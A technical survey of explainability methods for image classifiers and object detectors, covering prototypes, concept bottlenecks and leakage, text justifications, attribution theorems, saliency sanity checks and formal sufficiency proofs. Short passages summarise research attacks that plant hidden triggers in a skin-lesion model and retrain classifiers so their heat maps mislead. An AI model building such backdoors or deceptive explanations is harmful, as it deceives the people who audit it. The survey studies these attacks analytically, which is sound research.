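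| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, shortened | 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues tested each map by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels, those with the highest map values first, until the prototype's similarity score recovered. With the shortened VGG-13, recovery required restoring 13% of the pixels using the new map and 84% using the old one.

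The objection applies equally to detectors. PIEDet enlarges its grids much as ProtoPNet does, and the encoder in ProtoP-OD mixes information from the whole image after the prototype neck. A detector with small receptive fields would at least rule out some hidden evidence, since a feature vector on the hull can't depend on water outside its receptive field. It would probably lose more accuracy than a bird classifier does, because a detector has to draw boxes around objects that fill most of the image.

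### Bird species explained with pictures of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked ProtoViT, a transformer-based prototype classifier, by replacing its bird prototypes with the closest feature vectors they could find in photographs of cars. After fine-tuning, the model identified bird species with 85% accuracy, but its explanations were that the birds resembled car parts.

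They also planted hidden triggers in a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions. When a trigger appeared in an image, the prediction switched from benign to malignant. In one version of the attack, the explanation stayed the same as for the benign prediction, and in another it pointed to something unrelated to the trigger.

Both attacks require access to the model and its training, so they don't show that ordinary prototype models mislead people in this way. A user who saw a car beside a bird would also know that something was wrong. More importantly, the car experiment implies that even in a model no one has manipulated, the picture attached to a vector is poor evidence of what the vector measures, because a vector taken from a car can serve as a bird prototype. When a picture of a beak appears beside a beak, people tend to accept the match because it looks right, but the network might be responding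 to the curve, the colour or the compression.

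## Reporting parts by name

Words can be more specific than a prototype's picture. If a detector outputs "curved beak, red crown" and draws a box around each part, anyone can check both phrases against the photograph, but not whether the beak and crown determined the species score. A detector that recognises grebes by the water around them could still correctly report "red eye", a feature that separates grebes from similar birds.

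The names can come from people who label parts, from a layer of predefined concepts inside the network, or from a language model.

### Labels for parts and attributes

In 2014, Part-based R-CNN trained separate detectors for a whole bird, its head and its body, and identified the species from the features of all three. It could locate the head but could not describe its appearance. A detector that reports "red crown" needs training images labeled with attributes as well as parts.

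The CUB-200-2011 dataset of bird photographs marks the positions of 15 body parts and lists 312 attributes, with one paid annotator per photograph (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). The attributes amount to about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements across 11,788 photographs.

*PACO* (2023) outlines parts of everyday objects in about 76,700 images, with 75 object classes and 456 object-part combinations. It also labels each part's colour, material, pattern and reflectance. *Real Classification by Description* (2024), which uses PACO to test a vision-language model, gives the example "The rim of the bowl is black." PartImageNet has more object classes (158) but fewer images (24,000), and only 13 part names that apply across objects, so it can label a head but probably not the crown and beak separately.

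With such labels, a detector can learn "crown" as one more class to put a box around, and an extra layer can predict its colour. But the score for the bird needn't depend on either output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) tested a similar arrangement in bird classifiers. Predicting attributes as a side task lowered the species error from 17.5% to 16.2%. However, changing a predicted attribute didn't change the predicted species, because the network didn't use the predicted attributes to predict the species.

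### Computing the class from concepts

The main proposal of Koh and colleagues creates that path. In a concept bottleneck model, one network, g, predicts a value for each named concept, and a second, f, computes the class from those values alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The joint loss, summed over training images, is

L = Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij) ]

Here y_i is the true class of image i, c_ij indicates whether concept j is present, L_Y is the error on the class, and L_C is the error on a concept.

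Sequential training separates the two errors by training g on the concept labels, freezing it, and then training f on g's outputs. Independent training separates them further by training f on the true concept labels. In joint training, the class error also adjusts g, which can make the concept values better for classification but worse as measurements of what their names describe. Joint training with a very large λ approaches sequential training, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network.

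These are the results on the bird photographs, with 112 concepts:

| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept layer, so after training, Koh and colleagues fitted a linear layer to its features to predict the concepts. That worked clearly worse than training with the concepts from the start.

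In the bird models, f is a single linear layer, so its weights show which concepts distinguish two species. Suppose "red eye" has a weight of 0.5 for the western grebe and −0.1 for the Laysan albatross, while "white neck" has a weight of 0.4 for both. Lowering the raw value of "red eye" from 3 to −3 reduces the grebe's lead over the albatross by 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The same change to "white neck" doesn't affect the lead. The change in the lead is the concept's contrastive effect, and computing it requires no masked images. It reflects the bird's actual eye only if the "red eye" value depends on the eye.

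Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) comes close to a detector with a concept bottleneck. A detector crops out the objects, and the model predicts concepts from each crop and uses them to solve a task about the whole image. The concepts therefore explain the answer about the image, not the detections. A true bottleneck detector could put the concept layer between each object's feature vector and its class scores. The box would still need its own branch, because a concept like "red crown" doesn't indicate where the bird's tail ends. The named concepts would explain only the label.

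### Editing a concept

A bottleneck, unlike a heat map, lets a researcher change one concept value and see what happens to the prediction. Koh and colleagues used this to simulate an expert correcting a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Editing the concepts didn't always help. When λ was only 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, because the second network, f, had learned to use values that no longer matched their names. Independent models gained the most from corrections, presumably because their f had learned from true concepts, but they did slightly worse without them.

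Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck still got 48.2% wrong. The bottleneck evidently relied less on the background. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears on many backgrounds and is harder to predict from any one of them.

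### Leakage

Suppose woodpeckers and finches in a dataset all have red crowns. The model gives "red crown" a value of about 0.95 for woodpeckers and 0.75 for finches. A user sees "red crown" in both cases, but f can separate the species by checking whether the value exceeds 0.85. This is leakage: the concept value carries information about the class that the concept itself doesn't contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

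leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the class y, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ its graded value. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the crown is red leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the graded value leaves none. The leakage is 1 bit, which is everything needed to tell the species apart.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by giving the X-ray models one concept each. With the true value of a single concept, the error in the arthritis grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 using their own predicted value for one concept, and 0.42 using all ten. Their predicted value for one clinical sign therefore held nearly as much information about the grade as their values for all ten. The sequential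 models had errors of 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to those obtained with the true values.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training is not a complete remedy. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network on the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", so every true label was "no". A second network then had to classify each digit as odd or even from the two predicted probabilities. It scored 69% rather than the expected 50%. The probabilities varied slightly with the digit's shape, which was enough to help the second network even though the first had never been trained on odd and even.

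Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes the variations. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats a bottleneck with separate training and rounded values as free of leakage by definition, but the pattern of zeros and ones can still reveal the class. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Removing correlations between concepts did not help enough either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on one another.

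*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a prediction in the reverse direction, from each concept to its internal representation. Whatever the concept can't predict then counts against the representation. Other researchers have concentrated on detecting the problem:

- **Shuffled labels.** *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after assigning every image the concept labels of another. The concepts now carry no information about the image, so a model that depends on their meaning should fall to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. An earlier "label-free" bottleneck leaked strongly in these tests, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.
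- **Swapped classifiers.** *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the network that turns concepts into classes. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the original pair had developed a private code.

Some leakage may be worth keeping, because a strict bottleneck can't be accurate if the list of concepts omits something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a concept value carries extra information about the class, from inter-concept leakage, where it carries information about other concepts. Inter-concept leakage can correct errors, as when a clear view of a bird's wing helps predict the colour of a hidden leg. But this is a problem in an explanation, because the detector would report the colour of a leg that isn't visible in the image.

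### Names that don't come from the part

Even without leakage into f, the value for "red wing" may not come from the wing. In heat maps that Margeloiu and colleagues drew for individual concepts, the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. Those maps may not show what the model used, so hiding the part is a better test of whether the value depends on it.

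Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, hide the region that a concept describes, then the region of an unrelated concept, and measure how much the first concept's value changes. Hiding the wing should change "red wing" a lot, and hiding the feet should hardly change it. Two kinds of bottleneck model barely used the named parts on the bird photographs. Saralajew and colleagues report that the models' concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points whichever region Raman and colleagues hid.

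The labels are part of the problem. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy bird annotations by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if a branch hides the bird's legs. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict every concept label correctly without detecting any of the parts. Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks match the species-level labels about 97% of the time, so they must often be predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible.

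Saralajew and colleagues then tested how accurate a bottleneck could be if it used only the information in its concept labels. Their best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds from the ground-truth annotations of each photograph, while published bottlenecks exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, since the annotations contain mistakes and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses, but the gap is large.

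Most of the extra information came from outside the part. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each feature to a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy of species predictions made from the concept values fell from 72% to 43%. The restriction guarantees that each value comes from a known patch, but that patch may not show the part the concept names. Models trained on species-level labels used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) adds losses that encourage the model to predict each concept from the relevant region, but don't guarantee that it will.

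Cropping each object, as a detector can, would remove the water and the sky but leave the head. A detector that reports "red wing" and draws a box around the wing could still have computed the phrase from the head and the box from the wing.

### Sentences that distinguish classes

A fixed list of concepts can't mention anything its designers left out. Sentences are more flexible, and Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to write ones that distinguish a bird's species from others. The network receives the photograph and the species that a classifier has predicted. Its loss combines two aims:

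L = −log p(human sentence | image, class) − λ · E[ p(class | sampled sentence) ]

The first term trains the network to reproduce people's descriptions of the photograph. For the second term, the network samples its own sentence, and a separate classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct species.

A western grebe and a Laysan albatross can both fit the description "a large bird with a white neck and a black back". If the sentence classifier can't distinguish them from this description, the reward for a photograph of a grebe is 0.5, the same as for guessing. If adding "and a red eye" raises the reward to 0.9, and the network is equally likely to write either sentence, its average reward is 0.7. The gradient of that average with respect to the raw score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.1 for the shared description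 and +0.1 for the one with the eye. This term therefore makes the shared description less likely, even though it is true, because it doesn't help separate the two species.

This direct reward for distinguishing evidence made the sentences more specific to the right species, at least when judged by their text. Hendricks and colleagues ranked all 200 species by how closely human descriptions of them matched each sentence. The right species ranked 13th on average, compared with 24th for ordinary captions. The benefit to experts was smaller. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of five models for 91 photographs, and the full model's average rank was 2.78, compared with 3.11 for ordinary captions.

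The sentence classifier does not receive the photograph as input, so "red eye" gets the same reward whether or not the eye is visible. Only the first term discourages false details. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, 2018) therefore adds a check that the phrases match the image.

Neither version explains what the bird classifier used to choose a species. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their sentences justifications rather than introspection into how the model reached its output. The classifier chooses the species before the sentence is written, so the sentence can't influence that choice. When they supplied a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the label led the sentence to mention colours that weren't in the picture.

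### Detectors that reason in text

Recent vision-language models can write their reasoning before they answer, so the text may affect the result. *Rex-Thinker* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to finding every object that matches a phrase, such as "the person wearing a blue shirt". Grounding DINO first proposes numbered boxes around all the people. A language model with 7 billion parameters then plans what to check, writes an assessment of each numbered person, and lists the boxes that match. Every statement refers to a box, so a user can check it.

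The training has two stages. GPT-4o wrote about 90,000 examples of such reasoning, with the correct answers supplied in advance, and the model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

reward = 0.9 · F1 + 0.1 · format

F1 combines the precision and recall of the chosen boxes. The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the answer appear in the required places. When two people wear blue shirts and the model picks one of them and one wrong person, F1 is 0.5 and the reward is 0.55. If it picks the right two, the reward is 1 even if it wrote that both shirts are green, because neither score depends on whether the reasoning is true.

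The table gives results on HumanRef, a benchmark of phrases about people. The first column of scores is a variant of F1 averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The second is how often the model returns no box when nobody matches the phrase.

| Training | Matching score | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 81.4 | 53.5% |
| Answers and written reasoning | 82.3 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 83.5 | 68.2% |

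Reasoning modestly improved matching and greatly improved the rejection of false descriptions. It didn't help with phrases about interactions between people, where the final model scored 79.1 and the one trained only on answers scored 80.2. On RefCOCOg, a benchmark with other kinds of objects, the final model scored 83.2% without further training, below the 87.2% of the language model it was built from. Training on that benchmark raised its score to 89.2%.

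Jiang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. The matching score fell to 77.8 and the reasoning was often incoherent, so the full model's coherent reasoning comes more from GPT-4o's examples than from the reward.

Other models show a similar benefit. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) compared versions of three models with and without written reasoning on phrases about relations between objects. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 58.7% to 62.3% for Ovis2.5-9B. GLM4.1V-9B gained almost 11 points, but it was compared with its base model, so other differences in training may account for much of the gain. In aerial photographs, the model in *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2025) finds "the vehicle on the right of the vehicle on the lower left" by locating the lower-left vehicle first. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang,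 Huo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind Rex-Thinker, presents a language-model detector that matches or exceeds conventional detectors on benchmarks such as COCO, so using a language model no longer has to reduce accuracy in ordinary detection.

Writing an explanation can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models to classify images with explanations of increasing formality. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with statements in formal logic. Most of the drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. Explanations that named distinguishing features tended to accompany correct answers, but this doesn't show that the models used those features, because an easy image could improve both the answer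 and the explanation.

Better accuracy with reasoning shows that writing the text helps on average, but not that a particular answer followed from a particular sentence. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues point to earlier studies in which language models' answers didn't depend on their written reasoning. The editing test for bottlenecks would work here too. An engineer could stop Rex-Thinker after it has checked each person, change "Person 2 wears a red shirt" to "a blue shirt", and let it finish. If the answer still leaves out Person 2, it didn't depend on that sentence. The engineer could then restore the text and recolour the shirt in the photograph to see whether the model's description changes to match.

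## What can be guaranteed about explanations computed after training

Editing one sentence of Rex-Thinker's reasoning and rerunning the model shows how the edit affects the output for that photograph. A guarantee would also cover untested photographs, because it holds for every input of a stated kind, or with a stated probability. An average score doesn't guarantee anything about a single input, so a method whose heatmaps have most of their heat inside the box on average could still put most of the heat on a lamp post for the next pedestrian.

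Engineers can already get probabilistic guarantees about a detector's boxes. Conformal prediction adds a safety margin around each predicted box, using test images with known answers to set its width. The enlarged region C(X) then contains the real box Y with at least a chosen probability:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies conformal methods to railway signals. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) separates guarantees per object from guarantees per image, and the difference can be large. Suppose 90 photographs show one seal each and 10 show forty seals each. A procedure that covers every seal in the first 90 photographs and none in the others meets a 90% guarantee per image, but it covers only 90 of the 490 seals, or 18%.

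This method can't certify that heat maps are faithful, because it requires examples with known correct answers, and the correct heat maps for ordinary detectors are unknown.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that separate explanations can't be fully reliable even in principle. The argument has four steps:

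1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is meant to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour.
2. If the second model matched the first on every input, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original.
3. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. The user doesn't know which inputs those are. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so the user can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the model either.

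Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

An explanation can closely match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model makes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. A second model that uses race could imitate it well, because race is correlated with both, but "you were flagged because of your race" would misdescribe the first model. Similarly, the rule "report a boat wherever there is water" might agree on nearly every photograph with a detector that recognizes boats only by their hulls.

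A description can match a model on every input and still be easier to read, so step 2 is a weaker objection than it sounds. A toy detector that multiplies the water value by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next gives the same scores as a formula that multiplies it by 6. Rudin allows for such cases and would call the original model interpretable. But no one expects to find a short formula for a detector with millions of weights.

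Step 1 is easier to dispute. Most explanations of detections make a claim about one object in one image, so they aren't models of the detector. Such a claim can be far simpler than the detector and still be true. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found that YOLOv6 could not detect the frisbee in one photograph without the dog.

Some local claims can be proved. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. But engineers usually want to know about large changes, such as hiding a wheel, and these can have a large effect even when the gradient is small.

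A local claim can also be true but leave out what the user wanted to know. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They look nearly identical, so neither helps explain why the network scored the husky label higher.

The argument therefore rules out a simple explanation that is correct about everything a complicated detector does, but it does not settle what can be proved about narrower claims.

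### Attributions that add up to the score

An attribution method gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the score. The method is complete if these numbers always add up to the difference between the score for the real image x and the score for a baseline x⁰, such as a black image:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − f(x⁰)

Shapley values are complete, and so is Integrated Gradients, which fades the baseline gradually into the image and averages each feature's gradient along the way:

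φ_j = (x_j − x⁰_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) dt

Completeness guarantees that the attributions account for the whole score. Three toy detectors illustrate what it leaves open. Each has two features, the hull x₁ and the water x₂, which equal 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The baseline hides both.

| Detector | Score | Attribution of hull | Attribution of water | Score with the water hidden |
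|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the evidence | 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Needs both | 0.8x₁x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Needs only one | 0.8(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on all of these attributions. The hull's gradient at step t is 0.8t for the second detector and 0.8(1 − t) for the third, and both average 0.4. In every row the attributions correctly add up to 0.8, yet hiding the water halves the first score, reduces the second to zero and doesn't affect the third.

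An interaction term would distinguish the three detectors. It is the score with both features visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It equals 0 for the first detector, 0.8 for the second and −0.8 for the third. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* adds this kind of term to Shapley values. The drawback is the number of pairs to evaluate, which is already 1,176 for a 7 by 7 grid of patches.

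Completeness is also easy to satisfy. A map that gives the full 0.8 to the top left pixel is complete for all three detectors.

An engineer can apply Integrated Gradients, like ODAM, to the difference between two class scores. The attributions then add up to the change in that difference, but the same ambiguity as in the table remains.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues consider questions about what happens when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. For example, would making the water slightly brighter raise the boat score or lower it? They prove that attributions can be useless for answering such questions under four conditions:

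- **The method** is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- **The feature** can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values more than δ away. A black image usually meets this condition.
- **The possible models** include ones that behave in either of the ways in question near the image and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.
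- **The user** answers from the attribution alone.

For any rule for reading the attributions, the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present and the chance of recognising the second when it is present then add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin toss.

Two detectors can give a feature the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Let x be the brightness of the water, which is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. One detector's score is x. The other's rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Because brightness is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both detectors. But making the water slightly brighter than in the photograph raises the first score and lowers the second.

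This is a worst-case result about a large family of models, so it doesn't imply that the attributions for any particular detector are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images, then used attributions to predict whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. Single pixels are a harsh test, since users of detectors care about object parts such as wheels and hulls, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

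Among the detector methods, the theorem covers Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, which BSED approximates. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, ODAM, D-RISE, D-HSIC, VPS and EIVE, because their maps needn't add up to the score. This isn't an advantage, since they have no comparable guarantee. L-CRP is a borderline case. Its relevance roughly adds up to the class score, but it also depends on how the network is built, whereas the theorem assumes that only the function the network computes matters.

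Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on altered inputs instead, and they prove how well this works. Suppose the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature. If n random changes of up to δ are tried, the chance of detecting an output change of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten pixels of a watermark it is already about 20,000 runs. For a detector, L is also rarely known.

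*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. This is because equally accurate models can rely on the features in opposite orders. If boats and water nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a detector that relies mainly on hulls and another a detector that relies mainly on water. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. A ranking can still be faithful to one trained detector, but it may no longer hold after retraining.

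### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Some popular heat-map methods fail the random-weights check that D-RISE passed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomising the weights layer by layer from the output backwards.

Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which follows gradients backwards but sets negative values to zero, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. The positive and negative values in Integrated Gradients maps were soon scrambled, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture.

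In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Later researchers found the test less decisive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each image combined several objects and only one determined the label, because it highlighted that object for the trained network. But in an image of a single object, the object's edges dominate almost any map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights,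 but that the result also depends on how those weights are drawn.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran both tests on detectors. They found that the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of explanation method. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN on a visual assessment of how strongly the maps depended on the weights. With Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern persisted after they randomised the weights. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. However, they ran the label test only on SSD, where all the methods passed, and used only 15 images for the weight test.

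Passing these tests guarantees very little, since even a heatmap that highlights only the centre pixel of the predicted box would pass the random-weights test.

### Retraining a network to show a misleading map

Grad-CAM passes the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but a developer can still make its maps misleading. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three image classifiers with the loss

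L = L_classification + λ · L_fooling

A model can be trained to fool Grad-CAM using a loss with the same form as a joint objective. In one version, the second term is the mean squared difference between the heat map and a fixed target, such as a frame around the edge of the image. With ResNet50, this fooled Grad-CAM on 97.3% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

Another version swapped the two classes' maps in pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine, so that the map for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine. The swap worked well on VGG19, partly on ResNet50 and hardly at all on DenseNet121.

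Heo and colleagues also checked whether the manipulated networks relied on different pixels. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original network's heat map, the scores of the original and the manipulated DenseNet121 fell almost identically. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated network's map lowered the scores less than removing them at random. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as the original, but its heat map highlighted less important ones.

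A developer who adds a heat-map loss in good faith is minimising the same kind of formula as the developer in this experiment, who wanted to deceive. Dembinsky and colleagues' results suggest that adding the loss in good faith can have a milder form of the same effect.

Methods that combine gradients from many altered copies of an image are harder to manipulate. Getting SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, to produce a convincing false map lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the five highest-scoring ones) by about 10 points. D-RISE doesn't use gradients, so this attack doesn't directly apply to it. However, a developer might be able to train a detector to behave differently on masked images.

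### Sets of pixels with a proof

Formal explanations make a narrower claim and prove it. A set of pixels A is sufficient for a prediction if, with those pixels fixed, no change of up to ε in each of the others can alter the predicted class:

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with x′ = x on A and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε elsewhere

The whole image is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small set. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, a different team from the one behind the interpretable R-CNN, do this in four steps:

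1. Rank the pixels by how much changing each one alone affects the score, and start with the least influential.
2. Use a solver, a program that searches for either a proof or a counterexample, to check whether any permitted change to this pixel and the pixels already freed could alter the class.
3. If the solver proves that none can, free the pixel. Otherwise, keep it in the explanation.
4. Repeat for every pixel.

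The resulting set is sufficient as long as the solver never wrongly reports a proof. If the solver also finds a proof whenever one exists, the set is minimal, meaning that no single pixel can be dropped while keeping it sufficient, though it may not be the smallest sufficient set. On handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels with the ranking from step 1 and 294 with a random order.

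Sufficiency distinguishes between toy detectors that completeness couldn't tell apart. Suppose the hull and water features can each take any value from 0 to 1, and each detector reports a boat when its score exceeds 0.5. Fixing the hull alone is enough to guarantee the detection for the detector that needs only one feature, while the other two need both features fixed.

Formal explanations can also show what distinguishes one class from another, because each counterexample is an altered image that the network assigns to a different class. For a handwritten "1", VeriX marks which background pixels help rule out "8", "5" and "2". Most heat maps don't show this. But the counterexample may also change pixels that VeriX has already allowed to vary, so the marked pixel may not be solely responsible for the change of class.

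The main weakness of the guarantee is that it covers only brightness changes up to ε. VeriX used an ε of 5% for digits and only 0.5% for traffic signs, which is a far smaller change than hiding part of the image. The network may therefore still use pixels outside the explanation. With ε at 1%, every pixel of one handwritten "0" could vary without changing the prediction, so VeriX's explanation was empty, although the network obviously used the image. A boat detector that relied completely on water could also get an empty explanation if small changes in brightness never affected it.

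Within these limits, proving sufficiency makes a difference. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods, Anchors and SIS, that look for sufficient sets by sampling altered images, without proving that the sets are sufficient. At most 25% of the explanations these methods produced for digits were sufficient, and at most 3% of those for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

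### How large a network the solvers can handle

Even checking a single set of pixels is NP-complete for common networks, so the time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. VeriX took about 3 minutes per digit and 14 minutes per traffic sign.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Merging neurons in this way cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

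*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the exact checks with quick upper bounds on how far any rival class could get ahead. It frees many pixels at once by adding up the worst-case effects of the whole group and freeing it only if the class still can't change. Testing each pixel separately wouldn't be enough, because two pixels may be irrelevant alone but critical together, like the hull and the water for the detector that needs only one of them.

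For one traffic-sign network, FAME found sufficient sets averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, took 185 seconds and found sets averaging 338 pixels. For another traffic-sign network, FAME's sets were larger than those of VeriX+, averaging 333 pixels compared with 313. FAME's bounds also become looser in deeper networks. The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues explain is ResNet-2B, a small residual network for 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. They describe their explanations of it as the first formal ones for such a complex architecture.

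Detectors are much larger and take larger images. A 640 by 480 image has 300 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Even at one second per pixel, VeriX would take 85 hours to go through it, and each check would be far harder than on a small classifier. The proof would also have to cover non-maximum suppression in detectors that use it.

Of these systems, an aircraft-taxiing network in the VeriX experiments is the most similar to a detector. It estimates a plane's distance from the centreline using a 27-by-54-pixel greyscale image. VeriX proves that if the marked pixels stay fixed, changes of up to 5% to the other pixels keep the estimate within a set tolerance. A detector's box coordinates are also numerical estimates, so a similar proof could in principle cover them.

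For full-sized detectors, researchers have so far found sufficient pixels by running the detector, not by proof. Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Explain Once*, hide parts of the image and search for regions that still produce each detection in YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. For example, the upper curve of an apple was enough to produce the detection "apple". Their method explains all the objects in an image together, so an image with ten objects takes a tenth as many runs as explaining each object separately.

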